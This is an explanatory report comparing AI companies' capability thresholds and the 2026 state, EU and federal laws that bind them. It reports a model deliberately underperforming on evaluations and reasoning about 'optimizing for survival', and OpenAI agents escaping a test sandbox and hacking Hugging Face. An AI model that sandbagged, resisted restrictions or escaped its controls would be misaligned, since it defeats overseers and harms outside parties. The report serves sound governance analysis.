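3. It tests new models with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and with experts who try to get dangerous work out of them.
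4. If a model crosses the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the company adds safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
5. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision.

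OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels for each risk. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. It found that nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all 12 provide for their own revision. These counts don't measure how good each element is. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for instance, criticises OpenAI for leaving out the details of its capability tests.

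### How OpenAI tested Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

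On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which means that a model may have seen a test's answers in training.
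- OpenAI therefore built a private test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
- Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary user's account on the operating system into one with full control.

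A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that these tests covered too few systems to count as "many", but OpenAI chose the interpretation less favorable to itself.

Crossing the threshold delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. In tests using prompts designed to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch the rest.

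Models below the Critical level can also do damage. A few weeks before the August warning, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical.

### Where the wording differs

The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

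| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: the level Astra reached |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. A separate threshold covers novel weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
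| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of AI | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |

Google DeepMind tracks the same three risks. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few attackers could get access to it.

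The biological thresholds look more alike, but a model could plausibly meet OpenAI's before Anthropic's. OpenAI's High level covers help in creating a known threat, while Anthropic's threshold covers weapons that someone could both create and use, and that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is higher still. The model must replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, and the weapon must be able to do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

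OpenAI's research threshold describes how much help its researchers receive, while the second test in Anthropic's describes how fast AI improves as a result. Giving every researcher a better assistant may not speed up progress much if, for example, the researchers are waiting for computing power.

Google DeepMind has changed its framework since September 2025. On April 17, 2026, it added "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it plans to revise its framework too.

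### Five versions in less than five months

Anthropic's policy has changed the most often. The changelog lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the list of insiders its security must be able to stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, replaced the research threshold and removed cyber operations |
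| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the research threshold again |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed the commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors or when they all have strong safety measures.

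Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a research threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. It also dropped the requirement that Anthropic explain, if a model crossed the threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

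Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it, which looks convenient. However, it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models instead of waiting until one of them crossed the threshold.

Readers then disagreed about what doubling the pace meant, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that AI itself must improve twice as fast. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring the gains of two normal years, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

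Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment but set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 dropped them without explanation. About six months later, OpenAI put Astra at its highest level for the same kind of capability.

Anthropic had changed inconvenient requirements before. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the shorter deadline favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define each safety level before developing models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for not highlighting this change on its page of past versions, although a marked-up copy linked there did discuss it.

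### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

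The other reason is gaming. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Utilities had the same incentive to leave equipment off their lists of critical assets. Anthropic responded by making the consequences of a declaration less burdensome, whereas NERC took the decision away from the utilities.

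Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

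Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the change more closely. From its second version on, the old promise had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic added public goals and regular risk reports that also cover some unreleased models. Williams and Freund concluded that the value of the change would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

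Anthropic later paused without the promise, announcing on November 30, 2026 that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This weakens the argument that only a prior commitment could make the company stop. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

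### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met Anthropic's research threshold by itself. The next day, Anthropic declared in a share prospectus that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

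Measured progress had been so close to the threshold that a small measurement error could change the conclusion. In August Anthropic estimated that AI capabilities were improving at less than twice the earlier pace. METR, which reviewed that section without redactions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

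The declaration fits Anthropic's argument that companies will be more candid when crossing a threshold has milder consequences for them. Anthropic made it before a doubling was certain. But the public cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic redacted some of them to avoid helping other developers.

The declaration also changed less than it would have if Anthropic had adopted its own recommendations for the industry. It recommends that companies adopt security roughly equal to RAND Security Level 4, which aims to stop even state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, record and automatically check all critical AI development, and systematically test its models' behaviour.

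### Translating the thresholds into common floors

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert the companies' wording into minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. Companies could still set stricter ones. For misuse, the researchers start with the expected harm from each route of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

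They calculate the expected harm with and without AI, and add up the differences across all routes. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year by one route, 2% of them succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

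The researchers also account for how the model is released by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can exceed 1 when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. With a factor of 0.2, the model in the example would add only $25 million.

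An attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each has a 90% chance, it succeeds 59% of the time. A modest gain in skill at each step can therefore nearly double an attacker's chance of success.

Anterola and colleagues think a cyber floor is tractable. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and researchers can test models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. But OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other companies, and the numbers are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to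 the FBI in 2024. The success rates and exposure factors they use are their own illustrative estimates.

Such a floor would give companies a reason to choose inputs that keep their results low, as banks did with their estimates of default. If regulators set the floor at $100 million, the example model would cross it on public release. With an estimated success rate of 2.5% instead of 3%, the model would add only $87.5 million and stay below the floor, so auditors would have to check the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

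Anterola and colleagues found too little public evidence for the same method to produce a usable number for biological weapons, so they used the model to identify what evidence was missing. This is probably largely because biological attacks are rare, whereas cybercrime is common enough to produce statistics on attempts and losses. A regulator could still adopt a biological threshold, but it would rely on expert judgment about which capabilities are dangerous.

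A threshold for automated research needs no estimate of harm. The proposed procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Anterola and colleagues consider a floor based on this procedure feasible because it already covers the wording of all three companies. Anthropic's experience suggests two difficulties: its figures were too close to the threshold to give a clear answer, and progress can be measured only after the research behind it is done. A floor based on observed progress would be easier to audit than Anthropic's forecast, but it would trigger later.

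### Choosing a version and a test

If a regulator had statically adopted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in January 2026, the company would still be bound by its promise to pause and by the entry-level research threshold, which it was already struggling to test. The law would have no cyber threshold. Under dynamic adoption, version 3.0 would have removed the promise from the law unless the regulator had objected.

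The 90-day review that Congress set for toys would have been too slow for Anthropic's revisions. A regulator that received version 3.0 on February 24 would have had until May 25 to respond. By then Anthropic had issued versions 3.1 and 3.2, and version 3.3 took effect the next day. Most of these revisions were small, so a regulator could perhaps have reviewed only changes to thresholds and safeguards, but that would still have meant four reviews in less than five months. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so it can revise the policy without changing those obligations.

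A regulator would also have to choose which part of the policy to adopt. Enforcing Anthropic's own plans would require the company to do what it already expects to do. Applying its industry recommendations to every leading developer would be much more demanding, but would address Anthropic's objection to acting alone. Anthropic thinks outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers are probably the best way to carry out the recommendations.

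The tests are harder to adopt than the thresholds. The American toy standard specifies even where to put the microphone when measuring noise, but Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to specific tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports that decision, since a public test is of little use once models can solve every task or have seen the answers. But when the tests are private, outsiders have to trust the company's account of the results.

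A regulator could keep its own private test and replace the tasks as models improve, but it would have to compete with the companies for technical staff. Safeguards can also be expensive for the companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A smaller developer would also have to build or buy the monitoring system, and this fixed cost, like the cost of toy testing, is a heavier burden for small firms.

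## California, New York and the European Union: binding companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires every large developer to write, publish and follow its own frontier safety framework. The legislature did not choose among the AI companies' thresholds. A threshold that a company writes therefore has legal force in California, but only against that company and only until the company changes it.

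### What SB 53 makes binding

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include protecting unreleased model weights, using outside evaluators, managing the risks of the company's internal use of its models, and "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to recognise models with dangerous capabilities. A California Assembly committee added capability thresholds to the bill, drawing on a report by the state's working group on frontier AI. The law does not specify how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, which tests the company should run, or which safeguards must follow.

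The company must comply with its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep an unredacted copy for five years.

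The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but the duty to comply does not. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework may therefore have a defence for claiming that it complied, but not for failing to comply.

Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, though one release could involve several violations.

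A company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change does not need approval, and no California agency can object to it the way the Consumer Product Safety Commission can object to a new toy standard. A company whose model is approaching a threshold can therefore legally raise the threshold if it publishes its reasons, but it breaks the law if it keeps the threshold in the framework and ignores it.

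### The thresholds that the legislature fixed

SB 53 also contains numerical thresholds that no company can revise:

| Threshold | What it determines | Part of the yearly review? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Which models count as frontier models | Yes |
| More than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Which developers need a framework | Yes |
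| Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Which risks count as catastrophic | No |

The computing threshold covers both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not need a framework. It must still publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

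The harm threshold defines the "catastrophic risk" that a framework must address, but crossing it is not itself an offence. A risk qualifies only if it arises from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than it looks from the figures alone. Two hundred separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each would do $2 billion of damage but would not qualify, because no single incident would exceed $1 billion. An attack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model also appears to fall outside the cyberattack category, because that category requires the model to act without human oversight. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks has no such requirement.

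By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The department can only recommend changes, so the thresholds in these definitions will stay the same unless the legislature amends the law.

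Fixing thresholds in law would not necessarily weaken them. SB 53 does not adjust its dollar amounts for inflation. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 20 years would buy what about $554 million buys today, so the law would gradually cover smaller losses. The computing threshold could become stricter or weaker. Cheaper chips will bring more developers above it, but more efficient training will let others build equally capable models below it. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

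### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The report describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the relevant thresholds on all three cyber tests.

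The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for two kinds of protection. OpenAI had safeguards against people misusing the model, including monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts. The dispute was over safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

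The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the framework required them only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

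Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this. It relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

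The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found low rates of deception overall, but hiding abilities is one of the behaviours the disputed safeguards are meant to address.

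OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the proxy tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it might have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was gaming the framework. OpenAI clarified an ambiguous sentence in the report on the model the sentence affects, which is convenient for the company. T. R. Hardin's letter about boiler cutoffs similarly settled a disputed code without the full committee. But SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend the framework before the release and publish its reasons within 30 days. Because that lawful route was so easy, careless drafting is at least as plausible as deliberate evasion.

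The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the office was expanding its in-house AI expertise. The office has since announced enforcement actions against OpenAI, but they concern a different event, so the GPT-5.3-Codex violation remains an allegation.

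### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and it counts property damage only on a catastrophic scale. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

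The statute does not clearly exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED also reports that it does. A developer must report a model that uses deception to defeat the developer's own controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exception might not apply. Even then, the state would have to show that the models had used deception against OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

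The attack also renewed the argument about thresholds. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI had not given it that rating. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, but OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached the level that triggers the framework's strictest requirements.

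California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The suit accuses the company of obstructing the investigation and of testing dangerous models without proper oversight, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

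The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter to the case. The older laws let the state challenge misleading safety claims and dangerous testing even where SB 53's definitions don't cover them.

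### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by separating its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic said the policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

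| | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, as announced in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic's view of best practice | Compliance with SB 53 and other laws |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tiered assessment of capabilities |
| Rule for changes | Anthropic's own procedure | Under SB 53, publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change |

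The separation lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. It also lets the company decide which of its promises become legal duties, so some of what attracted legislators to the original policies can stay legally non-binding. API faced a similar incentive when it drafted its offshore standards.

Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its voluntary policy in some ways, but it covers cyberattacks, which the policy no longer does. The reason is probably that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. A fixed legal definition can thus keep a subject in a company's framework even when the company sets the threshold.

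SB 53 still has some bearing on the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A false claim about the policy could therefore violate the law, even if merely departing from the policy does not. No court has yet ruled on how to distinguish the two.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally differed in kind from California's law, but amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27,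 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments define large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the act, like SB 53, requires a framework explaining the developer's own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

New York's law differs mainly in its regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and will share enforcement with the state attorney general. Rulemaking could let New York add detail without new legislation, but it is uncertain whether the office could reject a company's threshold or impose its own. Any rules would also depend on the office recruiting staff who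 understand the tests.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The center also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby in opposing the Illinois bill.

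The auditors will check a company against its own standards. They may find that it skipped a test or left out a promised safeguard, but they have no outside threshold for judging the framework itself. An audit might still have exposed the ambiguity over GPT-5.3-Codex before the Midas Project did, because the auditor would have had to decide what the framework required. American offshore drilling gives some reason for caution, since auditors there often found that operators were not carrying out their written safety programmes. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor.

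Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits begin a year later, and the framework requirement appears to start then too, based on a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

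The European Union gives its regulator more power. The AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that developers can follow to show they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

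That chapter lets each company define its own risk tiers but limits how it may do so:

1. The company must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. For each risk, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
3. It must explain in advance which safeguards each tier would require.
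4. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
5. It must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting or updating it.

The second requirement addresses a weakness of SB 53, which lets a company keep a framework even after its models have crossed the highest threshold in it. Under the Code, the company still decides what risk is acceptable, and the AI Office does not formally approve each framework. But the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, demand further safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can therefore override a company's threshold in practice by deciding that the resulting protection is inadequate.

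| Law or code | Who sets the capability threshold | Who can challenge it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nobody, though the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Possibly the new office, through its rulemaking power | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Nobody, though auditors check compliance | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
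| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's criteria | The European Commission | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million. A developer that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

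The Code's incident rules are also broader than California's. A developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning about it, even if the breach injures no one and causes less than $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit that description more easily, although one could dispute whether the Code applies to a model still in testing.

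### Should the law require a minimum standard?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because a precise promise is easier to break and easier for the attorney general to enforce. A careful company with a detailed framework could face more legal risk than a careless company with a vague one.

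The political defence of SB 53 is that a bill with stricter minimum requirements might not have become law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it to KQED as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill in 2024 and accepted this one only after Wiener softened it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

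A better scientific defence of this approach is that safety tests can go out of date quickly. OpenAI revised or expanded its cyber tests in at least four safety reports between July 2025 and February 2026, partly because older tasks had become too easy. A statute that named the tests of early 2025 would have been out of date within months. OpenAI also had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, so a legislature could hardly have prescribed one. Letting companies revise their frameworks avoids the long delays that left OSHA with chemical limits from 1968.

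But this argument supports flexible tests more than it supports having no minimum requirement. Without choosing the tests, California could have required every framework to include a measurable threshold for each catastrophic risk in the statute, as the EU Code does for its own list. It could also have required companies to publish changes before relying on them. Neither rule would need mature science. It is still unknown whether the European approach leads to safer models, since the Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months.

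SB 53 raises the minimum in some respects. The legislature found that the leading developers already published frameworks but not all developers reported consistently enough. The law requires all of them to report and protects employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities. A company now takes a legal risk if it quietly ignores a threshold it has published, though it can still weaken that threshold openly.

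OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models. These rules would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped the month before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules later applied to smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

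A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage companies often could not. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold currently exempts those companies from its framework duties. Extending monitoring to them would weaken that protection, but exempting them indefinitely would leave a small developer that builds a dangerous model unmonitored. California may not be able to settle the question alone, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

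## The federal AI bills of 2026: who writes the threshold and who may change it

No federal law yet preempts (displaces) the state law SB 53, but two texts that circulated in Congress in 2026 would. Both use SB 53's harm threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who may block a model and on whether anyone except Congress could later tighten the rules.

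Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had published in June.

The other is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a small number of congressional offices. Politico obtained it and described it on October 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, dates the draft's last edit to September 29. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, much preferred the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft.

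| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | A computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million |
| Trigger for blocking a model | A present or impending risk of harm above the threshold | A foreseeable, imminent risk of the same amount of harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
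| Who defines the trigger | Congress | Congress |
| Who approves evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer hires them, under funding rules that Commerce writes | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
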